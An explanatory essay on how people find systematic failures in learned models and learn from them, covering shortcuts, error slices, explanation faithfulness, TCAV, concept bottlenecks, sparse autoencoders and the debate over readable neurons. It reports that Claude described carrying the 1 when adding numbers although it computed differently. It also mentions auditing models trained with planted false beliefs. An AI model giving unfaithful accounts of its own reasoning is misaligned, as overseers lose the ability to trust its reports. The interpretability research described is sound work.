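# How People and AI Systems Find Model Failures Together, and How People Learn from What Models Know

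## Systematic failures in learned models and why people look for them

A learned model is a computer program that gets its behaviour from examples. Its developers choose a general form, usually a neural network with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, and run a training procedure that changes those numbers until the outputs match the answers given with a large set of examples. The finished model turns an X-ray into a diagnosis, or a question into a reply, by steps that no programmer wrote and that are hard to work out afterwards. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that the company does not understand how its Claude language models do most of what they do.

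Every learned model makes mistakes. Some have nothing in common, but others form a pattern, called a failure mode, in which the model repeatedly errs on one kind of input or in one kind of situation. A failure mode matters more than a single mistake because it recurs whenever that kind of input appears, and because someone who knows about it can repair the model or stop relying on it there. Models also sometimes learn regularities that people did not know. In both cases, someone has to work out what the model has learned, and a test score is a poor guide to that.

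### Shortcuts

Developers normally test a model on a random part of the data that they held back from training. This catches a model that has memorised its examples, but not one that has learned the wrong thing from them. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a toy problem in which a small network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: go by shape, count the white pixels (the moons were smaller), or go by position. All three also work on test pictures drawn in the same way, because the shapes are in the same places. The network had learned position, and when the researchers moved the shapes around, it did no better than random guessing.

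Position was a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in use. Many papers call this a spurious correlation. The people who set the task intended shape to be the rule, but nothing in the training pictures showed this. The same problem occurs with photographs. Cows mostly stand on grass, so a classifier can do well by detecting grass and then miss a cow on a beach. Similarly, a classifier can detect a hospital's metal marker on an X-ray instead of signs of pneumonia. A larger collection of photographs does not necessarily help, because most of the cows in it may also be on grass.

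Current models still use shortcuts, but these explain only part of what the models can do. *Modality Fault Lines* (2026) tested 14 models that take in text, images and sound together. Without the images and sound, the models still scored 9 to 23 percentage points above the 25% expected from guessing, compared with roughly 45 to 55 points above it when they had all three inputs.

Models can also fail without relying on a shortcut, because a kind of case is rare in the training data, hard to see, or badly labelled. In one example from *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), three leading commercial models were shown camphor cubes and asked in Tamil whether the cubes were safe to eat. All three mistook them for sugar. The paper's cases were hand-picked, so they cannot show how common such errors are, but *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) also found that models tend to fail in the same way. It sorted 8,573 failures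 by 24 models on visual reasoning tasks into eleven causes. On tasks where five or more models failed, a median of 80% of the failing models did so for the same cause. Asking a second model to check the first is therefore a weaker safeguard than it seems.

### What an average leaves out

Suppose a model correctly classifies 95% of 10,000 test images, but only 40% of the 200 taken at night.

| | Images | Errors | Accuracy |
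|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 10,000 | 500 | 95.0% |
| Night photographs | 200 | 120 | 40.0% |
| The rest | 9,800 | 380 | 96.1% |

The night photographs are 2% of the data but account for 24% of the errors. The model errs on them about fifteen times as often as on the rest, but this isn't visible in the overall accuracy of 95% because a group that makes up 2% of the images can move the average by two points at most. Overall accuracy would be 94.2% if the model got every night photograph wrong and 96.2% if it got every one right. A developer comparing two versions by their averages could easily miss that one of them had completely fixed the problem.

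A slice is a subset like this one, whose members share a property and on which the model does worse than average. Slices are easier to spot among the errors than in the whole dataset. Fifty random errors will include twelve night photographs on average, compared with one in fifty random test images. But anyone who divides the data into enough small subsets will also find some with low accuracy by chance. If a model erred at random on 5% of images, about one in twelve subsets of ten images would contain two or more errors, giving an accuracy of 80% or less. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026), a method for finding slices automatically, allows for this by ranking the candidates. A slice ranks higher when the model gives the same wrong answer for its members and they resemble one another, and lower when it is very small.

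Gaps as wide as the one in the example occur in practice. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained a standard image network to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities. The network was accurate on 94.8% of new images on average, but on only 41.1% in the worst of the four combinations of hair colour and gender. The smallest combination, blond men, supplied 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. The network was nearly perfect on the training images in every group, so the gap appeared only when the researchers scored each group separately on new images.

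They could do that because the dataset records gender, but datasets often don't record the property that matters. In medical imaging, people usually slice the data by the attributes in patients' records. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that this misses any failure that comes from the image signal itself, such as a subtle difference in how a scanner acquired the picture.

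### Four things people and models do together

The first task is to find a failure. A machine can score and sort thousands of cases, while a person recognises what the bad ones have in common and whether it matters. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, tried both approaches on a model that detects collapsed lungs. A radiologist who looked through the model's errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. An automatic grouping of the same images, made without information about drains, produced a similar division, with drains in 17% of the images in its high-error group and 84% in its low-error group. On a second dataset, of bones and joints, the grouping separated almost nothing. It also took medical knowledge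 to see why the missing drains were alarming, since patients without one are untreated and their lives are at risk.

Correcting a failure is a separate job from finding it. A person decides which features should count, which the data did not make clear, and the model is adjusted to fit. *Toward a Unified Framework for Debugging Concept-based Models* (Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2022) describes how this can go wrong in models that reason through a set of recognisable concepts. In its example, a class consists of pictures with a green circle or a pink triangle, but every training picture in the class also happens to contain a yellow square. A person finds the square among the model's two concepts for that class and forbids it. The model can then learn the square again as the other concept. Sagawa and colleagues had more success with a model that classifies hair colour. They raised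 the worst group's accuracy from 41.1% to 86.7%, and lost little more than a point on average, by training for the worst group instead of the average and penalising large weights in the network. But their method needs a group label on every training image, so somebody must already suspect which groups will fail.

The third task is making decisions with a fallible model. A doctor or loan officer has a single case and the model's answer, perhaps with an explanation, and must accept or reject that answer rather than repair the model. She can add knowledge of the case that the model lacks and some sense of when to doubt its answers. Trusting the model more is not an improvement in itself. A person who accepts every answer does well when the model is right but also repeats all of its errors, which researchers call overreliance.

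In the fourth task, the model has picked up a pattern that holds in the data, and a person tries to learn it well enough to use it without the model. Anthropic mentions medical imaging and genomics as fields where examining the inside of a trained model can teach people about the science. Asking the model may not be enough, because it may describe a method people already know instead of the one it used. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of carrying the 1. Inside the model, they found two parallel computations, one estimating the sum's rough size and the other working out its last digit.

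### Faithful and plausible explanations

That description was plausible but unfaithful, and the distinction matters for all four tasks. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it describes what actually drives the model's output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that researchers often conflate the two, and that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case because people act on it.

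Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, deliberately built a flawed model to predict whether a defendant released on bail would flee or reoffend. It used race and gender, which law students had most often said it should leave out, and ignored previous jail terms and missed court dates, which they most wanted it to use. The researchers then generated a short list of rules to explain the model. The rules used jail terms and court dates but not race or gender, and gave the same output as the model in 98.2% of held-out cases. Among the law students who saw how the model really worked, 9.1% would have trusted it enough to deploy it, compared with 88% of those who saw the explanation.

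The trick works because the features in such data are correlated, so permitted facts about a defendant can stand in for forbidden ones. An explanation can therefore match a model's outputs without being faithful to the model. For example, changing only the race on a defendant's file could change the model's prediction, and nothing in the explanation would indicate this.

Readers cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by inspecting it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who could would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Better decisions do not prove faithfulness either. They imagine a tool that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with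 how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg think faithfulness is best treated as a matter of degree.

Measuring the faithfulness of a model's explanations is still an open problem. Researchers rely on indirect tests, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions across tasks and models. One common test measures whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do on other inputs. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) finds that language models' explanations of themselves do help on average, but about 7% of the explanations from leading models, and about 15% of those from two small ones, led every predictor to the wrong answer.

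### The kinds of evidence

Theory shows what can happen under stated assumptions. Lakkaraju and Bastani, for instance, prove that an explanation can match a model perfectly and still mislead, but the proof does not establish how often that happens in practice.

Automatically scored tests need a known right answer, so researchers often plant a fault in a model and check whether a tool finds it. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), the planted faults included reversed effects, such as greater age lowering the predicted risk of death instead of raising it. The auditor, a language model that could only query the altered model, found the age reversal in all three runs. That reversal changed the predictions for 96% of the training patients. The auditor never found a reversed effect of visuospatial disorder, which changed 18% of the predictions,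 and only slightly. A tool's score depends heavily on which faults researchers plant.

Planting a fault can also leave traces that a natural fault would not. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes false facts that researchers had trained into language models. An auditor could uncover them by asking a model whether it had any surprising beliefs, because the training documents used words like "surprising" heavily. Success on planted faults is therefore best read as an optimistic estimate of success on natural ones. Where no answer key exists, researchers often use a second model as the grader, and good prose may sway its grades. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) is named for that risk.

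Controlled experiments with people don't rely on an artificial judge, but most are small. Lakkaraju and Bastani divided 41 law students among four conditions, so their 9.1% is one person. The gap between 9.1% and 88% is wide enough to be credible even with groups this small, but smaller differences may not be. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), 25 people in each of five conditions saw eight exam problems with an AI's answers, half of them wrong. Between 40.9% and 47.3% of the answers people accepted were wrong, depending on the condition. People accepted only about 115 answers in each of the conditions with the lowest and highest shares, so chance alone could easily produce a difference of that size.

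Case reports describe failures that somebody found in a real system, so the fault was certainly natural. But they have no control. A report that a radiologist found the chest drains does not show whether another radiologist would have missed them, or how many searches with the same method found nothing and went unpublished. Observational records, such as data on how people perform before and after they start working with AI, cover far more people over far longer periods. They are hard to interpret because people who take up a tool differ from people who do not, and other things change at the same time.

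## How concepts are read from a model and changed by a person

Many of the tools researchers test in these ways start from a model's activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally while it processes an input. Each layer of the network uses the results of the one before, and a single layer can produce thousands of these unlabelled numbers. To find out whether a network responds to stripes, or to a hospital's marker on an X-ray, a person has to connect the numbers with a concept, a property that people can name or learn to recognise. The main methods differ in who supplies the concepts and when, and this determines which failures a person can find with them.

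### Concept directions

In TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), a method Kim and colleagues published in 2018, a person defines a concept by collecting examples of it. For stripes, she collects pictures of striped things and a second set of random pictures, runs them all through the network, and records the activations at one layer. If that layer has 1,000 activations, each picture is a point in a space of 1,000 dimensions. She then trains a simple classifier to find the flat boundary that best separates the striped points from the others. The concept direction is the vector v that is perpendicular to this boundary and points toward the striped side.

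A direction can also be found by averaging neuron activations. *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, an informal guide to the field, describes a hypothetical network with three neurons whose average activations are 0.8, 0 and 0.35 when the subject is cats. The line from zero to the point with those coordinates is the network's cat direction.

The existence of a direction shows that the layer contains information about stripes, but the network may ignore that information in its later steps. TCAV therefore checks whether moving along v would change the output. For a picture x with activations a(x), let h be the rest of the network, which turns those activations into a score for the class "zebra". The sensitivity of the score to the concept is

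S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v

The gradient ∇h lists how fast the score rises as each activation rises. With three activations, a gradient of (0.5, −0.2, 0.1) and a direction of (0.8, 0, 0.6) give S = 0.40 + 0 + 0.06 = 0.46. This is positive, so a small step towards "striped" would raise the zebra score for this picture. The TCAV score is the share of the class's pictures for which that is true:

TCAV = (number of zebra pictures with S(x) > 0) ÷ (number of zebra pictures)

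If S is positive for 160 of 200 zebra pictures, the score is 0.8. The score depends only on the sign of S, not its size, so a concept with a tiny positive effect on every picture scores higher than one with a large positive effect on three quarters of them. A meaningless direction can also score well by chance. To guard against this, Kim and colleagues fitted many directions with different random pictures and kept only the concepts whose scores differed reliably from those of random sets.

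The answer depends heavily on the examples. If most of the striped pictures show animals on grass, the boundary will partly separate grass from other backgrounds, and the "stripes" direction will partly represent grass. The tool can therefore pick up shortcuts, just as the models it examines can. It also tests only the concepts people choose. If a network recognises zebras partly by a photographer's watermark, a high score for stripes won't reveal this. A low score is also hard to interpret, because the layer may represent the concept in a form that no flat boundary captures.

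A person can also change the model's behaviour by adding a multiple of the direction v to the activations while the network runs. Researchers call this steering.

### Concept bottleneck models

TCAV examines a network trained without any concepts in mind. Koh and colleagues (2020) instead proposed building concepts into the network. Their concept bottleneck model has two parts. The first, g, turns an input x into a short list of concept values, c = g(x). The second, f, computes the answer from those values alone, y = f(c).

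In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) built a small concept bottleneck model that tells two species of sparrow apart by six concepts, including a striped chest, a white throat and a crested head. The first part of the model is a ready-made image network followed by six classifiers, one for each concept. The second is a logistic regression, which multiplies each concept value by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability.

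Developers can train the two parts in three ways. In independent training, f learns from the concept values that people recorded for the training pictures, and it gets g's output only when the model is in use. In sequential training, they train g first and then train f on g's predictions, so f can learn to allow for g's usual mistakes. In joint training, they train both parts at once to reduce the error in the answer plus λ times the error in the concepts. If λ is small, joint training will make the concepts less accurate whenever this improves the answer.

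A person can correct the concept values in the bottleneck for a given case, which is called a concept intervention. For example, a model with three concepts and invented weights outputs the probability that a bird is a Savannah sparrow. The first part of the model has failed to detect the stripes on the bird's chest, so a person who can see them changes the value for stripes from 0 to 1.

| Concept | Weight | Value from g | Weight × value | Value after correction | Weight × value |
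|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striped chest | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Warm-coloured eyebrow | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| White throat | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Score | | | −1.5 | | 1.0 |
| Probability | | | 0.18 | | 0.73 |

The probability is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score)). Changing the chest value raises it from 0.18 to 0.73, which is above 0.5, so the label changes to Savannah sparrow. Changing the eyebrow to 0 would raise the probability only to 0.38, and changing the throat only to 0.27, so someone with time to check only one concept should check the chest.

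An intervention applies to only one case. The first part of the model will probably miss similar stripes in the next photograph, so a lasting repair requires changing the model itself.

This kind of explanation is completely faithful within f, because the values and weights in the table account for the whole score. Anyone can work out the effect of a correction before making it. But the explanation depends on each value representing the concept it is named after, and training does not ensure that.

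### Leakage

Concept values often carry information that their names do not state. This is called leakage, and it is easiest to see when the values are fractions between 0 and 1. Suppose that in the training photographs Savannah sparrows mostly sit on fence posts and the other species mostly sits in grass. A jointly trained model could give "striped chest" a value of 0.9 for a striped bird on a post and 0.6 for an equally striped bird in grass. Both are above 0.5, so the screen shows a striped chest in both cases. The second part of the model receives the exact numbers, however, and with a weight of 10 and a constant of −7.5 it turns them into very different answers:

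- on a post: 10 × 0.9 − 7.5 = 1.5, a probability of 0.82
- in grass: 10 × 0.6 − 7.5 = −1.5, a probability of 0.18

The model is using information about the background that is hidden in the value for a striped chest, so interventions can have strange effects. If a person looks at the bird in grass, agrees that its chest is striped and sets the value to 1, the score becomes 2.5 and the probability 0.92. The label flips even though she only confirmed what the screen already showed. Setting the value to 1 also erases the hidden information about the background, so a true correction can make the answer worse if that information was useful.

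Independent training removes the training pressure for this, because f never learns to use small differences in g's output. Rounding every value to 0 or 1 also limits how much information g can pass to f, though in a model with many concepts, combinations of zeros and ones can still carry hidden information. Bogani and colleagues trained their two parts independently and used yes-or-no classifiers for the concepts, so their model has both protections.

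The designers of a bottleneck choose its concepts before training, and they need labels for them. For the birds, Bogani and colleagues trained the concept part on 28,470 recorded concept values, while the part that names the species needed only 51 photographs. They limited the list to six concepts so that people could read it quickly. But six yes-or-no concepts allow only 64 different descriptions of a bird, and any two birds with the same description must get the same answer. If the decisive feature is not on the list, a model without leakage cannot use it and loses accuracy, while a model with leakage uses it through the value of a listed concept. The user cannot fix this, because she can change the values of the listed concepts but cannot add new ones.

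### Sparse autoencoders

Nobody could list in advance all the concepts relevant to a large language model. An alternative is to examine what each neuron, an individual unit inside a layer, responds to. Early attempts had trouble with polysemantic neurons, which respond to several apparently unrelated things.

The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a combination of neurons. In the informal guide's example, neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". Neuron 1 would then fire for both cats and chairs, so looking at it alone would be confusing. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), still lists superposition as a hypothesis.

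A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the combinations. It is a second, smaller network that takes a layer's activations x, rewrites them as a much longer list of features z, and rebuilds x from that list:

z = ReLU(Ex + b)  and  x̂ = Dz + d

E, b, D and d are the numbers that training adjusts, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each column of D is a direction in the original activations, and z gives the amount of each direction that the current input contains. In its standard form, training minimises

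L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ (|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises large values in z, which pushes most of them to zero and leaves each input with a few active features. Developers also fix the length of D's columns, because training could otherwise avoid the penalty by shrinking z and enlarging D.

Adding a fourth concept to the guide's three neurons shows the effect of the penalty. If cat is (1, 1, 0), chair is (1, 0, 1), bread is (0, 1, 1) and kitchen is (1, 1, 1), the activations (2, 2, 2) could mean one cat, one chair and one piece of bread, or a strong signal for a kitchen. Both descriptions reproduce the activations exactly. When the columns have equal length, the penalty term is about 4.2 for the first description and 3.5 for the second, so training favors the kitchen. That is a reasonable guess, but the objective doesn't measure whether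 the model's later steps treat the input as a kitchen.

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) used this method to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer language model. Later autoencoders are far larger. One set for the open model Llama 3.1 8B has about 131,000 features for a layer with 4,096 activations.

Training gives the features no names, so labelling is a separate step. A program collects the passages on which a feature is most active, marks the words that activated it, and asks a language model what they have in common. A stricter procedure also tests the label by asking another model to use it to predict the feature's activity on new text, then comparing the predictions with the real values. On Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, feature 585 in the Llama set has the label "instances of the phrase 'clean up' and related variations",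 written by GPT-4o mini, a small commercial model. The page draws its examples from 24,576 passages of 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) each, or about three million tokens in total. The label could miss a behaviour that is rare in that text.

Labels based on a feature's strongest examples tend to make it seem cleaner than it is. The informal guide describes a feature that researchers had understood as "God" until closer inspection showed that it could also activate on vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and sometimes on logically unrelated text. The guide also reports that different teams got different features from the same model. Barez and colleagues list this instability among the method's known faults, along with features that never activate, duplicate features, splitting, and absorption. In splitting, one concept turns into several narrower features. In absorption, a narrow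 feature takes over part of a broad one. For example, a feature for words beginning with S might not activate on "snake" because the snake feature already covers it.

A readable label is also weak evidence that the model learned the concept. Researchers find features with sensible-looking labels even when they train an autoencoder on a network with random weights, because some of the pattern is already in the text. *Methodological disaster zone*, a commentary on a Stanford website, points out that sparse autoencoders did worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts in language models.

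A person can intervene by changing a feature's value, rebuilding the activations from the edited feature values and letting the model continue. She didn't choose the features, and a language model usually named them. When a concept she needs is missing from the labels, she may see nothing unusual. The concept may be in the reconstruction error x − x̂, spread over several features, or represented by a feature with a misleading label. Someone who searches the labels for "chest drain" and finds no match cannot tell whether the model lacks the concept or the autoencoder failed to capture it.

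### Readers that answer in sentences

A list of features can be a poor way to describe a structured thought, such as "the user probably wants the earlier version", so newer tools use a language model to turn activations directly into prose. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) compared two of these tools with sparse autoencoders.

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations, which it receives as input alongside the question. The user picks a stretch of text that the examined model has processed and asks, for example, what the model predicts will come next or whether it has detected an error. A natural-language autoencoder writes a free description of the activation at a chosen position in the text, without being given a question. As with a sparse autoencoder, the aim is to compress the activation into a form from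 which it can be rebuilt, but here that form is a passage of text. In the comparison, one request to the natural-language autoencoder could cover up to 32 positions and returned a description for each. The sparse autoencoder returned the 15 most active features at each position, with their labels.

An oracle answers a user's question about an activation in free text, while a natural-language autoencoder describes the activation without being given a question. Both can in principle mention anything that language can express, whereas a bottleneck model is limited to a fixed list of concepts. But users can see when a concept is missing from that list. The other two tools can produce a fluent sentence about any activation, even if they were never trained to recognise the internal state it represents. In that case, they may describe a related idea or guess from the surrounding text. A question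 such as "Is the model trying to deceive the user?" makes this worse because it supplies the concept that the person asking hopes to find.

The text these tools produce also tends to describe topics and leave out causes. Karvonen and colleagues had a record of prompt edits that changed a model's behaviour. For those edits, the tools' output nearly always mentioned both the thing edited and the behaviour, but the natural-language autoencoder's text explicitly stated that one caused the other in only 0.6% of cases. Its reader has to infer the connection from the two ideas appearing close together. In this study, none of the three tools improved an AI agent's predictions of the effects of edits.

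Another approach is to study the internal states that the examined model could itself put into words, which Gurnee and colleagues (July 2026) call verbalizable representations. The descriptions use the examined model's own vocabulary, so no second model has to invent them. By definition, though, this approach excludes states that influence the output but that the model cannot put into words, and those states might well contain knowledge unfamiliar to people.

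### Are single neurons readable after all?

Sparse autoencoders and many of the newer readers rest on the belief that neurons are too tangled to study. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, challenged that belief in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published on 15 October 2026. He argues that most neurons have one main meaning and that researchers misread the evidence for superposition. Cammarata had helped to establish the older view, and he presents the new one as a working hypothesis.

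Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image network, that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it detects a V shape, though for years researchers cited it as proof that networks pack unrelated things together. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes push its activity in the opposite direction. He explains many other puzzling neurons by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's meaning branches out during training. One neuron in a language model detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another fired on "pr", on random-looking strings from web addresses and on some Bengali text. When he decoded the strings and translated the Bengali, he found that they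 were "pr" words too.

The essay and the reports on it give figures for three networks.

| Network | Earlier finding | Cammarata's finding in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1, last layer | Almost no neurons interpretable | 99–100% easily interpretable in a version with an improved architecture |
| GPT-2 XL, an early language model | 1.7% of 307,200 neurons interpreted (2023) | About 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning |
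| Qwen3-32B, a recent open language model | None given | Roughly 90% have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood |

The Qwen3-32B figures come from preliminary audits and refer to "poles". A neuron in this kind of model can take positive or negative values, and the audit counts the two sides separately. thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, an essay that quotes the audit at length, points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures can't be compared directly, since they describe different models. Even the two figures for GPT-2 XL, which Hindustan Times reports, measure different things. The 2023 project counted neurons whose machine-written explanations predicted their activity well, whereas the new figure counts neurons that Cammarata, working with modern AI tools, judges to have one main meaning. The 70% figure depends much more on what counts as one meaning than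 on sampling error, which is about four points either way for a random sample of 500.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects to the essay on this point. He called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", and said that its definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. For example, someone who knows the history of the "iy" neuron can say it has one meaning with offshoots, while someone who sees only the text that activates it would reasonably count two. An investigator who expects a common theme and searches long enough will usually find one.

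Nanda also worries that understanding part of what each neuron does would not guarantee a complete picture. For example, a neuron for pointed objects might contribute to something dangerous when it fires together with a neuron for socks, and people could not tell this from either label.

Others at OpenAI were far more enthusiastic, and one employee wrote that the essay might come to mark a major moment in the history of science. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had been discussing acquiring or partnering with Goodfire in the preceding months, so this praise is not entirely disinterested.

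Some support for neurons came before the essay. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a language model's computations about as sparsely as an autoencoder's features do. Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed on 10 November and concludes that neurons are "sparse, concisely describable, and predictable". It partly avoids the argument about single meanings by sorting each neuron's activity into one or more modes. One neuron, for instance, mostly concerns Colorado but has a rare second mode for tornadoes. The paper also tests written descriptions by whether they help predict a neuron's activity, which is a better standard than whether they sound unified. Cammarata is one of its five authors, so it is not an independent check.

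In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. They did this work outside Goodfire, in a fellowship programme at Anthropic. To find what a neuron adds, they used the Jacobian lens, which reads a vector inside a model by its effect on the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the word "John" when the subject is either the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, but its contribution is the same each time. An existing automatic description of when it fires does not mention John. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

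This supports Cammarata's broad conclusion with a different measure, but it does not confirm his 90% figure, because a neuron could contribute unrelated concepts at different times but never together. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although these neurons generally represent related concepts. In Part 2 of their study, neurons chosen by their meaning detected harmful text better than keyword searches but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

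A model's answers depend on many neurons, so it matters whether people can understand groups of them. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) searched Llama-3.1-8B for small groups that are both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour within at least one layer. Groups of up to 128 neurons passed both tests on 10.3% of new prompts. The behaviours included grammatical agreement, fixed phrases and arithmetic. Most prompts still have no such compact explanation, though a better search might find more.

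In Cammarata's essay, Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". Removing 18 "Lion King" neurons lowers the probability of that answer to 0.24, and the model answers "Simba" instead. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers leaves the probability at 0.91. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked how much such a demonstration proves. His results do not refute Cammarata's, because he used smaller models and different groups of neurons. But each of his groups had only 12 neurons, so he could test all 4,096 possible subsets.

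Yavuz's first experiment used questions about capital cities. Setting 12 chosen neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer over the wrong one by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Replacing the 12 neurons' values with their values from other capital questions barely changed the preference, and the values were nearly constant from question to question. The preference depended on these neurons, but they did not seem to contain anything about Paris or any other particular city, even though the 27% drop looks like good evidence that they hold knowledge about capitals.

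The second experiment, which was closer to the riddle, used two-step questions. Yavuz ran the first step alone, such as "Who is the main character of The Lion King?", and copied the activations of 12 neurons from that run into the run on the full question. In most cases this changed the answer from the final one (Scar) to the intermediate one (Simba), which copying random neurons never did. All 12 neurons were rarely needed. On the Lion King question, four were enough in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. For many questions, either of two subsets with no neurons in common could change the answer. Copying in activations from a different two-step question also weakened the right answer considerably, so part of the effect was general disruption. Yavuz therefore recommends adding a control that replaces the neurons' values with those from other inputs, because a comparison with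 random neurons does not show whether a group holds specific content or is needed for every question.

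## Theories of what human–AI collaboration requires

Every method for interpreting a model produces something a person has to use, such as a label or a sentence. Researchers disagree about what that person should then be able to do. The oldest standard is whether she gets better at the task itself. Newer standards are whether she and the model can refer to the same concepts, or whether she can predict what the model will do.

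### Michie's three criteria

Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, wanted learning programs to be intelligible as well as accurate. He already listed intelligibility to the user as an aim of machine learning in *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning* (1982). In 1988 he proposed three criteria of increasing strictness, which *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) sets out:

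- Weak learning: the system's predictions improve as it gets more data.
- Strong learning: the system also states what it has learned in symbols, for example as a rule.
- Ultra-strong learning: the system also gets its rule across to the user, who then does better than someone who studied only the data.

The comparison in the third criterion matters because people can learn from examples without help. Someone who studies 500 labelled photographs of sparrows may work out a good rule herself, so only what she learns beyond that counts as the machine's contribution.

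Accounts of the third criterion differ on whose performance must improve. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* refers to the joint performance of user and system, while *Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* (2020) refers to the person alone. Joint performance can rise because the machine performs most of the task, even if the person has learned nothing, so the person's own performance is the better test of teaching.

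For a long time nobody tested it. As Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) explain in *Ultra-strong machine learning*, accuracy was easy to measure and comprehensibility was not, so the definitions of the 1990s kept only accuracy. They proposed a measure. The comprehensibility C(S, P) of a rule P for a population S is the average accuracy with which people from S classify new cases after studying the rule briefly and putting it away. If C(S, D) is the accuracy of similar people who studied only the data D, Michie's third criterion becomes

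C(S, P) > C(S, D)

Suppose a model is right in 95% of cases, people who read its rule are right in 75%, and people who studied only the examples are right in 60%. The system passes because people did better with the rule than with the examples alone, even though they are still far less accurate than the model. If the examples alone had brought people to 80%, the same rule would fail. This can happen in practice. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, 2020) reports that people did worse with some machine-learned rules than without help.

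The measure depends on the population, so a chess rule could pass with grandmasters and fail with beginners. It also averages over random cases, so a reader can score well and still get a rare kind of case wrong every time.

*Learning to Play* (2026), a book on game-playing AI, says that most modern machine learning meets only the weak criterion, including AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Language models are harder to classify. They will state a rule on request, which looks like strong learning, but the criterion assumes that the machine uses the rule it states. The assumption held for programs that output logical rules, because the rules were the program. The assumption fails for Claude, which added two numbers by another method but said that it had carried the 1.

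The ultra-strong test would not reveal that a model states a good rule it doesn't follow, because people who read the rule will still improve at the task. This mismatch is harmless for someone who wants to learn about sparrows, but it will mislead someone looking for the model's failures.

### Human and machine concepts

Michie's criteria also assume that people have the symbols they need to express what the machine learned. Been Kim, the Google DeepMind researcher behind TCAV, questions this. In a diagram she proposed in 2022, circle H contains the concepts people have, and an overlapping circle, M, contains the concepts machines have. TCAV can test only for concepts from H, because a person has to supply the examples. A sparse autoencoder can find a direction that belongs only to M, but labeling it in ordinary English makes it look like a human concept.

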